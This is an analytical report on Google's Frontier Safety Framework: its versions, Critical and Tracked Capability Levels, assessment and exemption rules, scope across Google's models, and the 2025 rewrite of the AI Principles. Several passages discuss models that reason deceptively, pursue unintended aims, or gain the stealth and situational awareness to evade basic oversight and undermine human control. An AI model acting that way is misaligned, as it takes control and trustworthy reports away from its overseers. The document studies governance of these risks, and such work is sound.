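# Google's Frontier Safety Framework and the company's other AI rules, reviews and disclosures

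## Google, DeepMind and the Frontier Safety Framework

The Frontier Safety Framework is a set of protocols that Google uses to detect and reduce severe risks from its most capable AI models, such as help with a biological weapon or a large cyber attack. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, published the first edition in May 2024. The current edition, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), is version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026.

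Besides the Frontier Safety Framework, Google has a company-wide statement of values for AI, a security framework, internal reviews before launch, rules for users and a yearly public report on how it governs AI. Its parent company, Alphabet, describes AI risks to investors. Several of these measures usually apply to a single product, such as the Gemini chatbot.

### Alphabet, Google and Google DeepMind

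Alphabet Inc. is Google's publicly traded parent company. Its *Form 10-K* for 2025, the annual report it files with the US securities regulator, describes Alphabet as "a collection of businesses", of which Google is the largest. Alphabet reports Google's results in two segments, Google Services (including search, advertising and YouTube) and Google Cloud (which sells computing to other organisations). It reports its non-Google businesses, including the self-driving car company Waymo, as "Other Bets".

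Google is by far the largest of Alphabet's businesses. According to Alphabet's *Information about Segments and Geographic Areas*, part of the same filing, the Other Bets brought in $1.5 billion of the group's $402.8 billion in revenue in 2025, or less than 0.4%. Alphabet has centralised some of its AI work, including advanced research and the development of its frontier models, to support all of its businesses.

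Google DeepMind, the laboratory that builds the Gemini models, is part of Google and not one of the Other Bets. Google formed it in 2023 by merging two laboratories that had worked independently, Google Brain in Mountain View, California, and DeepMind in London. The merger was slow to take effect in practice. According to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), researchers kept working on two continents, which complicated decisions.

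Google has since moved more teams into Google DeepMind. In April 2024 it transferred the Responsible AI teams there from its research division to bring them "closer to where the models are built and scaled", according to Google's *Building for our AI future*. It moved other responsibility teams into a central Trust and Safety group. The Gemini app team also joined Google DeepMind, as chief executive Sundar Pichai announced in Google's *The AI opportunity*.

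Google DeepMind's leadership and the place of its safety staff in the organization both changed in the summer of 2026. On 5 August, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) told employees in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Koray Kavukcuoglu would run Google DeepMind and report to Pichai. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and longtime chief executive, gave up daily management to become the laboratory's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist.

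Later that month, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google was moving an AI responsibility team of about 90 people out of the laboratory and into the organisation that handles lobbying and public policy. Some inside the company feared that the team would lose independence and become worse at spotting risks in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also raises a concern about the team's access. The move is the opposite of the 2024 transfer, which had brought such staff closer to the people who build the models. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the change affects decisions under the framework, because Google leaves those decisions to "the appropriate governance function" without naming it.

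### The layers of AI governance

Google's February 2026 progress report (Google, 2026) lists the Frontier Safety Framework and the Secure AI Framework alongside its content safety policies and Prohibited Use Policy. The table lists the company's other AI rules, reviews and disclosures.

| Document or process | First date | Addressee | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Principles | 2018; rewritten 4 February 2025 | Google as a whole | Values that guide the development and use of AI |
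| Secure AI Framework (SAIF) | 2023 | Google's own engineers, and outside organisations that adopt it | Protection of AI systems against attack, theft and tampering |
| Prohibited Use Policy | 2023 | Users of Google's generative AI products | What users may not do with them |
| Frontier Safety Framework | 17 May 2024 | Google, as developer of frontier models | Severe risks, and some lesser ones, from model capabilities |
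| Launch review | Internal process, no single date | Google teams with a model or product to release | Approval before release |
| Responsible AI Progress Report | Yearly; newest February 2026 | The public | How Google governs AI |
| Form 10-K and proxy statement | Yearly; newest 10-K covers 2025 | Alphabet's investors | Business risks, and matters for the shareholder vote |

The Prohibited Use Policy sets rules for people outside the company. The progress report and the investor filings are disclosures, and they mostly describe limits on what Google may build that are set in other documents. Of these documents, only the Frontier Safety Framework has thresholds for what a model can do.

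### Editions, thresholds and risk domains

Google DeepMind lists four editions:

- Version 1.0, 17 May 2024, with four risk domains: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research.
- Version 2.0, 4 February 2025, with an exploratory approach to models that reason deceptively.
- Version 3.0, 22 September 2025, with a threshold for harmful manipulation.
- Version 3.1, 17 April 2026, with a lower tier of thresholds, a fuller account of the process and a glossary.

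*Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced the first edition as a preparation for risks that were beyond the capabilities of models at the time. It also set out the idea on which every later edition rests, which is to identify the paths by which a model could cause severe harm and then find the least capability a model would need to play a part.

That minimum is a Critical Capability Level (CCL), a level of capability at which a model, without mitigations, may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 3.1 has five CCLs. It also adds a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which mark a risk of significant but not severe harm. The new tier is meant to help Google spot less extreme risks sooner, according to Flynn, King and Dragan's 2025 post *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, which Google updated in April 2026.

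Google sets an alert threshold slightly below a CCL because it tests models at intervals, and a model that is under the CCL today might reach it before the next round of tests. The alert threshold gives early notice of the same severe harm as the CCL, whereas a TCL concerns a smaller harm.

The thresholds fall into four domains. The first covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model reaches the CCL here if it gives people with low to medium resources enough "uplift", meaning help beyond what they would have without generative AI, to add expected harm on a severe scale. The TCL has nearly the same wording, with "significant but not severe" harm in place of severe harm. An analyst at GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, objects in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that Google never explains what separates the two in practice. The framework's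 glossary has no entry for "significant" or "severe".

Google sets one CCL and no TCL for cyber attacks. A model reaches the CCL when it helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. Harmful manipulation also has a single CCL, which Google labels exploratory. It covers models that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings.

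The fourth domain combines machine-learning research and development (ML R&D) with misalignment, in which models pursue aims their developers did not intend. Google reasons that a model able to speed up AI research could weaken society's ability to manage every other AI risk. One CCL applies when a model "has been used" to make AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. The other applies when a model can fully automate the work of any team at Google working to improve AI capabilities, at about the same cost.

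The acceleration level is worded oddly for an early-warning system. The other CCLs describe what a model could do, but a model reaches this one only after the acceleration has happened, so the alert threshold has to provide most of the warning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) lists in its contents the finding that there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although some components of the work are becoming automated.

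The same domain has a TCL for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it when it can understand its own circumstances and evade basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control. The GovAI analyst thinks this may be the most important TCL to get right but finds it vague, because Google does not specify which evaluations would show that a model had reached it.

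### The five steps

Under version 3.1 of the framework, Google identifies risks, assesses the inherent risk, applies mitigations, assesses the residual risk and then decides whether to accept it. The company repeats this process as needed, on different versions of a model, before and after release.

Google identifies risks by using its own research and outside work to decide which ones could be significant or severe. It then writes specific scenarios and thresholds for them. This process produced the current four domains, and the company has committed to keep looking for others.

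In the inherent risk assessment, Google examines what a model could do without restraints. The company carries out a critical capability assessment before the first external deployment of a new frontier model (roughly, one that nears or exceeds Google's other models in general capability). It mainly uses "early warning evaluations", which test for the scenarios from the first step. Testers try to give the model the aids a determined user would, such as extra computing time and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks), because a test without them could understate what the model can do when others use it.

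Later versions of the same model first get a lighter check, in which Google looks at general benchmarks and facts such as the model's size and origin. It repeats the full assessment only if the new version has meaningful new capabilities or a material gain in performance, and if Google believes the gain could materially undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. Google may also skip the assessment for small, low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, if its governance function finds the remaining risk acceptable even assuming the model has reached a threshold.

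Mitigation comes in two kinds. Security mitigations keep outsiders from stealing or altering the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Google grades these mitigations by security level and recommends a level for each CCL. Deployment mitigations limit what people with access can do with the model, or what the model can do by itself. Google does not fix the measures in advance for models beyond the current frontier, and may choose them when a model reaches the threshold.

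Residual risk is the risk that remains after these measures, and in the fourth step Google tests how well they work. For a model at a CCL, it must also prepare a safety case, a reviewable argument that the severe risks tied to that CCL have fallen to an acceptable level. The term comes from older safety-critical industries. *Safety case template for frontier AI*, by Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, defines a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risk is acceptable, and offers a template for arguing that a model is unable to do serious harm in cyberspace. Google cannot argue inability, because it needs a safety case only when a model has reached the CCL. Its case must rest on safeguards and circumstances instead.

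Risk acceptance is the decision itself, and the rule depends on the threshold:

- If a model has reached no CCL or TCL, Google deems its risk acceptable for further development and deployment.
- If it has reached a threshold for misuse, Google must judge both the remaining risk and the security of the weights to be adequate. The judgement on remaining risk applies only to external deployment.
- If it has reached a threshold for ML R&D or misalignment, the judgement on remaining risk also covers high-risk internal deployment, such as letting the model automate AI research inside Google.

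The difference follows from who could do the harm. A model that helps criminals is dangerous mainly once criminals can use it, and Google considers background checks and access restrictions adequate against misuse by its own staff. A misaligned model could do damage even if Google never released it.

### An invented model at the cyber thresholds

Suppose Google trains a new frontier model, Larch, and wants to release it to the public. In the early warning evaluations, Larch scores above the alert threshold for cyber attacks but below the CCL, and it reaches no threshold in the other domains.

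Google must now assess how close Larch is to the CCL, analyse the risk and prepare a response plan, with internal and external experts "as needed". Most such plans will consist mainly of safeguards, but a plan may also change the alert threshold if Google judges that the risks remain acceptable and that Larch is still distant from the CCL. Such a change can be reasonable, because testers set the threshold on incomplete knowledge and one that every new model crosses gives no useful warning. However, Google itself decides whether to change the threshold its own model has crossed, and it does not define "distant" numerically.

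None of this delays the release. Cyber has no TCL, so a model between the alert threshold and the CCL has not reached any level that triggers a decision on residual risk. Google deems its risk acceptable under the first acceptance rule, and the only additional requirement is the response plan.

Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reached the alert threshold for cyber tasks without providing the uplift that the CCL requires, though Gemini 3.1 Pro was the stronger of the two at those tasks. The company continued to apply mitigations. These findings appear in the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the summary that accompanied the model. ConductAtlas, a website that annotates company documents, reproduces part of the card.

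Some months later, Google gives Larch another round of post-training, the stage that refines a model after its main training run. Larch's general benchmark scores jump. Google still counts it as the same model because its basic capabilities come from the same main run, so the lighter check comes first. If Google believes the jump could undermine its earlier reasoning, it must repeat the full assessment before releasing the new version. If it does repeat the assessment, the testers have to decide whether Larch has reached the CCL.

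They have no score to consult, so they must interpret what the definition means by "sufficient uplift", "high impact" attacks and harm at "severe scale". This difficulty is not unique to Google. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, calls clear thresholds for extreme cyber risk "inherently difficult" to establish, because new vulnerabilities keep appearing while old ones get patched. A fixed test score would soon go out of date. But with a flexible definition, two competent teams could look at the same results and disagree about whether Larch had crossed the threshold.

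Say that Google finds it has. The duties become much heavier:

1. Google develops safeguards against the capability. They may include further training to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring, action against abusive accounts, identity checks, and the detection and repair of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals).
2. It tests those safeguards, for example by having people attack them, and assesses the residual risk.
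3. It writes a safety case.
4. The governance function reviews the assessment and the safety case, and must find the residual risk acceptable before the external deployment takes place.
5. After release, Google may revise the assessment in the light of incidents. If it makes a material change to the safety case, the governance function reviews it again.

Google must also either raise the security of Larch's weights to the recommended level or determine in some other way that the weights are adequately protected. Meanwhile, its employees may use Larch, because the review of cyber safeguards applies only to external deployment.

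Google strictly requires a safety case, then a favourable review, before general release, but the standard the reviewers apply is much looser. Google sets no maximum probability of harm and no minimum rate at which safeguards must stop attackers. It concedes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis", and it wants mitigations to be proportionate to the model's expected impact, "thus balancing safety with innovation". This appears to mean that Google considers the burden on its users and developers when deciding whether a safeguard is necessary.

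The reviewers may also consider what rivals already offer. If another company has released a model with the same capability and weaker protections, Google can conclude that Larch adds little risk. Google uses a world without generative AI as the baseline when it decides whether Larch has reached the CCL, but it may then use the present world, including rivals' models, when it decides whether the release is acceptable.

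Some invented figures show how much difference this can make. Suppose the chance of a severe cyber attack in a given year is 2% without generative AI, 5% with an unprotected Larch and 2.5% with a well-protected one. Releasing the protected version then adds half a percentage point. Now suppose a rival's poorly protected model has already raised the chance to 4.5%. An attacker whom Larch refuses can use the rival's model instead, and releasing Larch might add only a tenth of a point. That smaller increase is easier to accept, though Larch's safeguards are the same in both cases.

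Google's reasoning is sound but incomplete. Holding back Larch would protect few people if attackers had an equally good tool, and Google acknowledges in the framework that some mitigations lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them. But when several companies reason this way, each can point to the others, and the least careful developer at the frontier lowers the standard for the rest. Google lists rivals' models as a factor its reviewers could consider, along with the strength of the safeguards, the scale of the release and the record of past misuse. It doesn't say how much weight each factor should get, so the people making the decision determine how far the comparison lowers the standard.

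### The division of labour with Google's other rules

Google states in version 3.1 that the framework adds to its other responsibility and safety practices, which deal with the framework's severe risks and with many lesser ones. In the first edition, Dragan and colleagues similarly described the framework as complementing Google's existing practices and its research on alignment, which aims to make models act in accordance with human values.

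The claim is that the framework covers a narrow band of extreme dangers, while the general practices cover all dangers, including the extreme ones. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice or produces sexual content would ordinarily fall under the content safety policies, which also cover child safety and dangerous content. A model that could help someone build a chemical weapon falls under the same policies and, if it is capable enough, under the framework's thresholds as well. Google notes that its other rules may require stricter measures than the framework does. A favourable decision on severe risk therefore does not mean that a product is fit to launch.

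Some of these layers depend on each other. The Frontier Safety Framework's security mitigations rely on the Secure AI Framework and on Google's ordinary security infrastructure, so a weakness in either would also weaken the protection of a model that has reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL). Both frameworks come under the AI Principles. Google describes the Frontier Safety Framework as a way to develop and deploy AI consistently with the Principles, so a change in them can change the framework's purpose even if its thresholds stay the same.

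The arrangement is least certain for harms of intermediate size. For example, a model might let petty criminals run many more ransomware attacks on dentists and small shops, locking their files and demanding payment. Google might judge that the losses, though real and widespread, fall short of severe scale. With weapons of mass destruction, a harm of this size could trigger the TCL and with it a formal review of residual risk. The cyber domain has no such level, so Google would rely on the Prohibited Use Policy, account monitoring and the launch review.

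## Which organisations, models and products the framework covers

The Frontier Safety Framework applies to models, and it covers departments and products only through the models they build or use. This limit dates from the first edition, *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, which focused on severe risks "at the model level".

One Gemini model may answer questions in Search, draft emails in Gmail and write software for a bank that rents it through Google Cloud. If the model could help someone make a nerve agent, it would have that ability in all three places, so it makes sense to test for it once, before Google deploys the model anywhere. Whether Google has to run the test depends on what counts as a frontier model and a release.

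### What counts as a frontier model

The glossary in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) defines a frontier model as one that has learned from a large data set, shows significant generality, performs a wide range of distinctive tasks and has "high-impact capabilities". Its general capabilities in reasoning and acting as an agent must also "near or exceed those of other Google models".

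The comparison is with Google's own models, so the standard rises whenever Google builds a better one, which can happen quickly. Google opened Gemini 4 Argon to the public on 13 October 2026, and *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) called it the company's "latest frontier model". Fifteen days later, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) called Carbon the "strongest model".

A relative standard works well as long as dangerous abilities rise with general ones. If Google's best model is below every CCL, a weaker model is probably below them too, and fully testing it would add little. But if the best model has reached a CCL and Google has released it because its safeguards are strong, a cheaper, less capable model might also have reached that CCL.

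Suppose, using invented numbers, that Google's best model scores 100 on an index of general ability, that models tend to reach the cyber CCL at about 80, and that Google wants to launch a cheap model that scores 85. Google does not define "near", so it could decide that 85 is too far from 100 for the cheap model to count as a frontier model. It would then not have to do a full assessment of a model that is probably past the CCL. Google writes that it "may" run a lighter check on non-frontier models to see whether they need the full assessment. That check would probably flag the cheap model, but Google doesn't promise to run it.

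Other developers also treat models differently depending on whether they consider them "frontier" models. OpenAI published no technical safety report for its GPT-4.1 model, saying it was "not a frontier model", according to the business magazine Fortune.

Google treats versions and checkpoints (saved states of a model in training) as the same model if their base capabilities "stem primarily from the same foundational training run", so a shared product name is not enough. Argon and Carbon are both called Gemini 4, but Carbon was a new model if it came from a separate training run, and it then needed a full assessment before its first release. If it came from the same run as Argon, it was a later version and needed only the lighter check at first.

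Training after the main run can change a model considerably. According to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, the company gave Deep Think extra reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on multi-step reasoning and theorem-proving data. Deep Think would presumably count as a version of an existing model under Google's later 2026 glossary, and so would get the lighter check first.

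Google could test every version of a model, as the framework requires, but publish results for only one. A Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company would release a fuller safety report "once per model family". An AI governance expert worried that Google might stop publishing separate results for versions fine-tuned for work such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the base model.

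### "Google" and "Google DeepMind" in the four editions

The framework began referring to "Google" rather than "Google DeepMind" in the edition before version 3.1, though the older editions were never addressed to the laboratory alone. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a GovAI researcher describes the wording in version 3.1 as a change from earlier versions, but the previous edition already used it.

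In the main text of version 1.0, Google DeepMind (2024) named itself only once, when mentioning chemical, radiological and nuclear tests it was already running, and presented the framework as an addition to Google's practices. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) has a governance rule "for Google models", under which bodies such as two Google DeepMind councils and a Google-wide Trust & Compliance Council would approve response plans. The text of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), published almost seven months before version 3.1, no longer mentions Google DeepMind. Version 3.1, the newest edition, goes slightly further in the same direction by changing a reference to enabling "AI innovation and deployment" to "Google's AI innovation and deployment".

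On a plain reading, the framework covers frontier models from any part of Google, including Google Research and Google Cloud. This makes little difference at present because Google DeepMind builds the Gemini models and its own launch forum approves their release, as Google reported in February 2026. It would matter if Google moved model development to another division.

Google removed the councils from the framework when it removed the laboratory's name, and replaced them with the unnamed governance function. The commitment now clearly covers the whole of Google, but it is harder for outsiders to tell who in the company must carry it out.

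### Exemptions for small releases, later versions and internal use

Google defines an external deployment as a release to "entities outside of Google" and an internal deployment as one restricted to Google employees. It must fully assess a new frontier model "prior to" the first external deployment. In version 3.0, Google had promised an assessment "for" that deployment, which could be read as allowing the tests to come afterwards.

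Version 3.1 also added the exemption for small, low-risk releases. The glossary describes these as private releases to particular groups or organisations, and Google sets no maximum number of users. The governance function must assume that the model has reached a threshold and, if that threshold is a CCL, must include a safety case in its decision. Replacing a measurement with a pessimistic assumption is reasonable for ten trusted testers under contract, but Google relies on that assumption much more heavily if the "small" group is several thousand people at outside companies.

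Argon's release shows how awkward the category can be. Google at first withheld the model from the public, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). It offered Argon to a select group of cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program, according to Kovacs's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (2026). Zorz's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reports that these defenders received the model without its cyber guardrails.

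The release was private and limited, so it could fit the glossary's description of low risk, but its users faced fewer restrictions than the public would later. Google needed the exemption only if it had not completed the full assessment. In that case, the governance function would have had to assume that Argon was past the cyber CCL, then accept the risk because the users were vetted and few in number. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists the Fairwind Program among the company's mitigations, which suggests that Google regards the choice of users as a safeguard in itself.

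In version 2.0 of the framework, from early 2025, Google required a review of the safety case for a model past a critical capability level only before "general availability deployment", meaning a public release for production use without significant restrictions on users or uses. Restricted releases needed no such review. Google extended the requirement to all external deployments in version 3.0.

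The rules for later versions of a model have become looser. In version 1.0 of the framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure of the resources behind a model, and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. By version 3.0 this schedule was gone, and a new assessment was due if a model version had meaningful new capabilities or a material gain in performance. Version 3.1 added a second condition, that the gain could undermine Google's earlier reasoning. A model version can now be much better than the last one and still avoid the full assessment if Google thinks its earlier reasoning holds.

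Google compares each new version of a model with the last checkpoint that had a full assessment, rather than with the version just before it. Small gains therefore accumulate. If five updates each add three points on a benchmark, the fifth counts as a gain of fifteen points. Version 3.0 of the framework limited the duty to check new versions to the period before Google retired the model or deployed a more capable one. Version 3.1 dropped that limit, so the arrival of Carbon does not by itself free Google from checking new versions of Argon.

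Internal use is exempt from the misuse safeguards, so Google could give its staff a model past the critical capability level (CCL) for biological weapons without the refusals and monitoring that the public version would need. For models at a threshold for AI research or misalignment, the framework includes a review of "high-risk" internal deployments. In version 3.0, this review applied to "large scale" deployments instead. The new wording fits the danger better, since a few agents with control over training runs could do more damage than a writing assistant on every employee's computer.

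However, the framework sets no fixed deadline for fully assessing a model that Google keeps entirely in-house. The only such deadline is the first external deployment, and the review of high-risk internal use begins only after Google has found that a model reached a threshold. Google does commit to run its risk process "as appropriate" throughout development, and it may use evidence of its own research progress to judge whether a model is near the CCLs for AI research. It would probably notice a dramatic acceleration in that research. A model that had quietly become able to evade oversight would be harder to notice, and Google would decide when to test for it.

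### Hard cases

Google does not name any products, cloud customers or Alphabet sister companies in version 3.1 of the framework. Some of the answers below follow directly from the framework's definitions, and others are inferences from them.

| Case | Does the framework apply? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini inside Search, Workspace or Android | To the model, with no separate assessment for each product | Stated for the model; inferred for the products |
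| Google's own fine-tuned version of Gemini | Yes, as a version of the same model | Stated |
| A cloud customer's fine-tuned Gemini | Probably only through Google's assessment of the original | Inferred |
| A video generator or a narrow biology model | Not as a frontier model, though Google may check it | Stated as a general rule; inferred for these types |
| A robotics model derived from Gemini | Probably, as a version of Gemini | Inferred |
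| Another developer's model on Google Cloud | No | Inferred |
| Models that Waymo or Isomorphic Labs builds | No | Inferred |
| An agent product with added tools | Yes for tools that Google can foresee; doubtful for later ones | Stated for testing; inferred for later tools |

**Gemini in Google's products.** When Google adds an already released model to Search, no new capability assessment is due because the first external deployment has already happened. This may differ for a model that has reached a misuse threshold. The governance function must then decide that the added risk from "the proposed external deployment" is acceptable, and it can consider the size of the audience, among other factors. Google could reasonably read this as requiring a new decision when a model goes from a few thousand developers to everyone who uses Search. It could also treat the move as a product launch, which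 has its own review.

A small model running on an Android phone may have been trained to imitate a large one, and may inherit some of its abilities without sharing its training run. In version 1.0, Google DeepMind described safeguards for "models and their descendants". Version 3.1 doesn't include that phrase, and under it the small model would probably count as a separate, non-frontier model.

A customer that fine-tunes Gemini through Google Cloud, such as a bank, produces a model that fits the glossary's definition of a version, because the base capabilities still come from Google's training run. Read literally, the framework would require Google to check every customer's version for material gains in capability, but it more likely refers to Google's own post-training. The customer has no duties under the framework in either case, so Google has to account for the risk in its original assessment,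 where it can consider "capability improvements after the risk assessment" and the chance that someone will defeat its safeguards. This is a sensible way to handle thousands of customers, but it depends on how well Google predicts what they will do.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini* page lists Veo (video), Lyria (music), Genie (interactive worlds) and Gemini Robotics separately from Gemini, as "specialized models". Veo and Lyria do not perform the wide range of tasks that the definition of a frontier model requires. Gemini Robotics is less clear. If its base capabilities come mainly from a Gemini training run, it is a version of a frontier model even though the page lists it separately.

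Biology is the most troubling case. A model that designs proteins or viral genomes could give real help with a weapon but lack the general abilities that the definition of a frontier model requires. The optional check for non-frontier models doesn't suit such a model well either, because the check draws on facts such as size and type and on general benchmarks, where a narrow model would look harmless. Google might still notice the danger when it tests a frontier model that can use the biology model as a tool.

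The same definition of a frontier model applies to open-weight models such as Gemma, which anyone can download. Google may accept weaker protection of a model's weights if it judges that the benefits of open release outweigh the risks.

Google compares a frontier model with "other Google models", which implies that the frontier model is itself Google's. Other developers' models appear in version 3.1 only as a point of comparison when Google decides how much risk its own release would add. Google could therefore sell access to a rival's poorly protected model without having to assess it under the framework, then cite that model's availability as a reason why a new Gemini model adds little risk.

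**Alphabet's other companies.** Waymo and Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company, are part of Alphabet but not Google, and Google makes no commitment on their behalf. This matters little for general-purpose models, because Alphabet develops its frontier models centrally, but more for Isomorphic Labs, whose field is close to the biology case above. If Google gives either company a new Gemini model, the release is an external deployment in the literal sense, because the recipients are not Google employees, though it might well qualify for the small-group exemption.

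**Agents with added tools.** The framework covers a model combined with tools that exist at the time of the test, because Google's testers add tools and other scaffolding to the model to assess the "systems that will likely be produced with the model". Google expects any acceleration in AI research to come from models combined with workflows, "rather than the model alone".

Tools built after a model has been tested are harder to cover. Suppose a model completes 20% of a set of cyber tasks alone and 35% with the testers' tools. A year later, a product team builds an agent around the same model that completes 60%. The model's weights haven't changed, so there is no new version to trigger a lighter check or a full assessment. Google may choose to run its early warning tests again, but the product's launch review is the check most likely to catch the increase before people use the agent. Monitoring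 may reveal it after release.

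## The AI Principles and their 2025 revision

Google's AI Principles concern what the company should build and for what purpose. They apply to all its AI work, however weak the model, whereas the thresholds in the Frontier Safety Framework depend on what a model can do.

A camera system that picks known protesters out of a crowd needs no frontier model and comes nowhere near a Critical Capability Level (CCL), so only a rule about purposes could stop Google from building it. In other cases a principle is too general to help. For example, an engineer cannot work out from a promise to build AI safely how much assistance with a nerve agent is too much, or when to test for it.

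Google's AI Principles contained both objectives and prohibitions from 2018 until 4 February 2025, when Google removed the prohibitions. Google can weigh an objective, such as avoiding unfair bias, against its other aims, but a prohibition rules out an option whatever its benefits.

### The 2018 text

Google wrote the Principles after its staff protested against Project Maven, in which the company supplied AI to the Pentagon. In April 2018, thousands of employees signed a petition asking Sundar Pichai to cancel the work, and dozens resigned the following month, as Kelleher reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

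Pichai published the Principles on 7 June 2018. Google described them as "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". They began with seven objectives, under which AI should:

1. benefit society;
2. not introduce or worsen unfair bias;
3. go through careful design and safety testing;
4. stay under human direction and open to feedback;
5. protect people's privacy;
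6. meet high scientific standards;
7. be available for uses that accord with the other principles.

To judge whether a use was acceptable, Google would consider the technology's main purpose and how easily someone could adapt it to a harmful one. It would also consider whether the technology was unique, how large its impact would be, and whether Google was supplying a general tool or building something for a particular customer.

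After the objectives came a list headed "AI applications we will not pursue":

- **Overall harm.** Google would not pursue technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm. Where the risk of harm was material, it would go ahead only if it believed that the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks", and would add safety constraints.
- **Weapons.** The ban covered weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury.
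- **Surveillance.** The ban covered technologies that gather or use information for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".
- **International law and human rights.** The ban covered technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of either.

The item on overall harm was a balancing test, although it appeared in a list of things Google would not do. The other three were prohibitions, but their wording left room for argument. Kelleher called the pledge vague, and Maven is an example of the problem. Kelleher described the project as the analysis of drone footage, while the news agency AFP, in Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025), described it as research into helping weapons systems identify targets. The weapons ban probably would have covered Maven under AFP's description, but might not have under Kelleher's,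 because the software's principal purpose was to interpret images.

Google wrote in 2018 that it would continue to work with the armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. Google's *AI Principles*, as they stood in 2024, repeated the four kinds of AI application that the company had said it would not pursue, and added that "this list may evolve".

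### The 2025 text

Google's *AI Principles* in their current form consist of eleven commitments under three headings.

Under "Bold innovation", Google commits to developing and deploying AI where the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. It also commits to advancing research through the scientific method and "rapid iteration", using AI to speed up discovery in fields such as biology and mathematics, and solving real problems and making the results widely available.

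"Responsible development and deployment" covers human oversight, safety and security research, and testing and safeguards against harmful outcomes and unfair bias. It also covers privacy, security and intellectual property.

Under the principle "Collaborative progress, together", Google wants to provide technology that others can build on, work with researchers, governments and civil society, and support a wider community of developers.

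The table compares the two texts by subject.

| Subject | 2018 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits and risks | Proceed where likely benefits substantially exceed foreseeable risks and downsides | Develop and deploy where likely benefits substantially outweigh foreseeable risks | Kept, almost word for word |
| Unfair bias | Avoid it, particularly over race, gender, income, belief and other listed traits | Avoid it through design, testing and safeguards | Kept, without the list of traits |
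| Safety | Strong safety practices, "appropriately cautious" systems, monitoring in appropriate cases | Rigorous design, testing, monitoring and safeguards; investment in research | Reworded; caution gone, testing firmer |
| Accountability | Feedback, explanations and appeal; human direction and control | Human oversight, due diligence and feedback | Weaker; explanations and appeal gone |
| Privacy | Notice, consent and control over data | Promotion of privacy and security | Weaker |
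| Science | Rigour, open inquiry and shared knowledge | Rigour, open inquiry, rapid iteration and faster discovery | Kept and expanded |
| Harmful uses | Work to limit them, judging each use on stated factors | No equivalent | Removed |
| Overall harm | On the list of applications not to pursue, subject to a benefit test | No equivalent, apart from the general benefit test | Removed as a separate item |
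| Weapons | Prohibited | No equivalent | Removed |
| Surveillance against international norms | Prohibited | No equivalent | Removed |
| International law and human rights | No technology whose purpose contravenes them | Oversight, due diligence and feedback "to align with" them | Weaker |
| Intellectual property | No equivalent | Respect for it | Added |
| Governments and civil society | General promise to work with "stakeholders" | Named as partners on shared challenges | Added |

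Google's 2018 principles already required benefits to be substantially greater than risks, both in the objective on social benefit and in the item on overall harm. The 2025 clause, now under the heading on innovation, is nearly identical but applies to more projects.

Suppose a defence ministry asks Google for software that selects targets for an armed drone, and Google concludes that more accurate strikes would spare many civilians. The 2018 principles would have required Google to refuse, because they ruled out software whose purpose was to help injure people, whatever the benefits. Under the 2025 text, Google can accept if it thinks the benefits are large enough.

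The AI Principles used to refer to international law and human rights when describing projects that Google would refuse. The 2025 revision instead refers to them as a goal of the company's oversight, alongside "user goals" and "social responsibility". NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) calls the new reference "almost meaningless". Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) objects that Google doesn't explain how its products will align with human rights.

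The new clause could cover more than the old ban in one respect. The ban depended only on a technology's purpose, so it did not obviously cover an ordinary image-search tool that a police force used to hunt dissidents. Due diligence and oversight could cover that case, because they can take account of how customers use a technology. But the police force is also a user with goals, and Google gives no rule for conflicts between a user's goals and human rights. The old ban was much clearer in the cases it covered.

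### 4 February 2025

In the last week of January, Google's website still listed the applications that the company would not pursue, according to *If you don't like Google's AI principles… well, it has others* (Bicheno, 2025). On 4 February, Google published the new Principles, version 2.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework, and its sixth annual progress report on responsible AI, and announced all three in one post.

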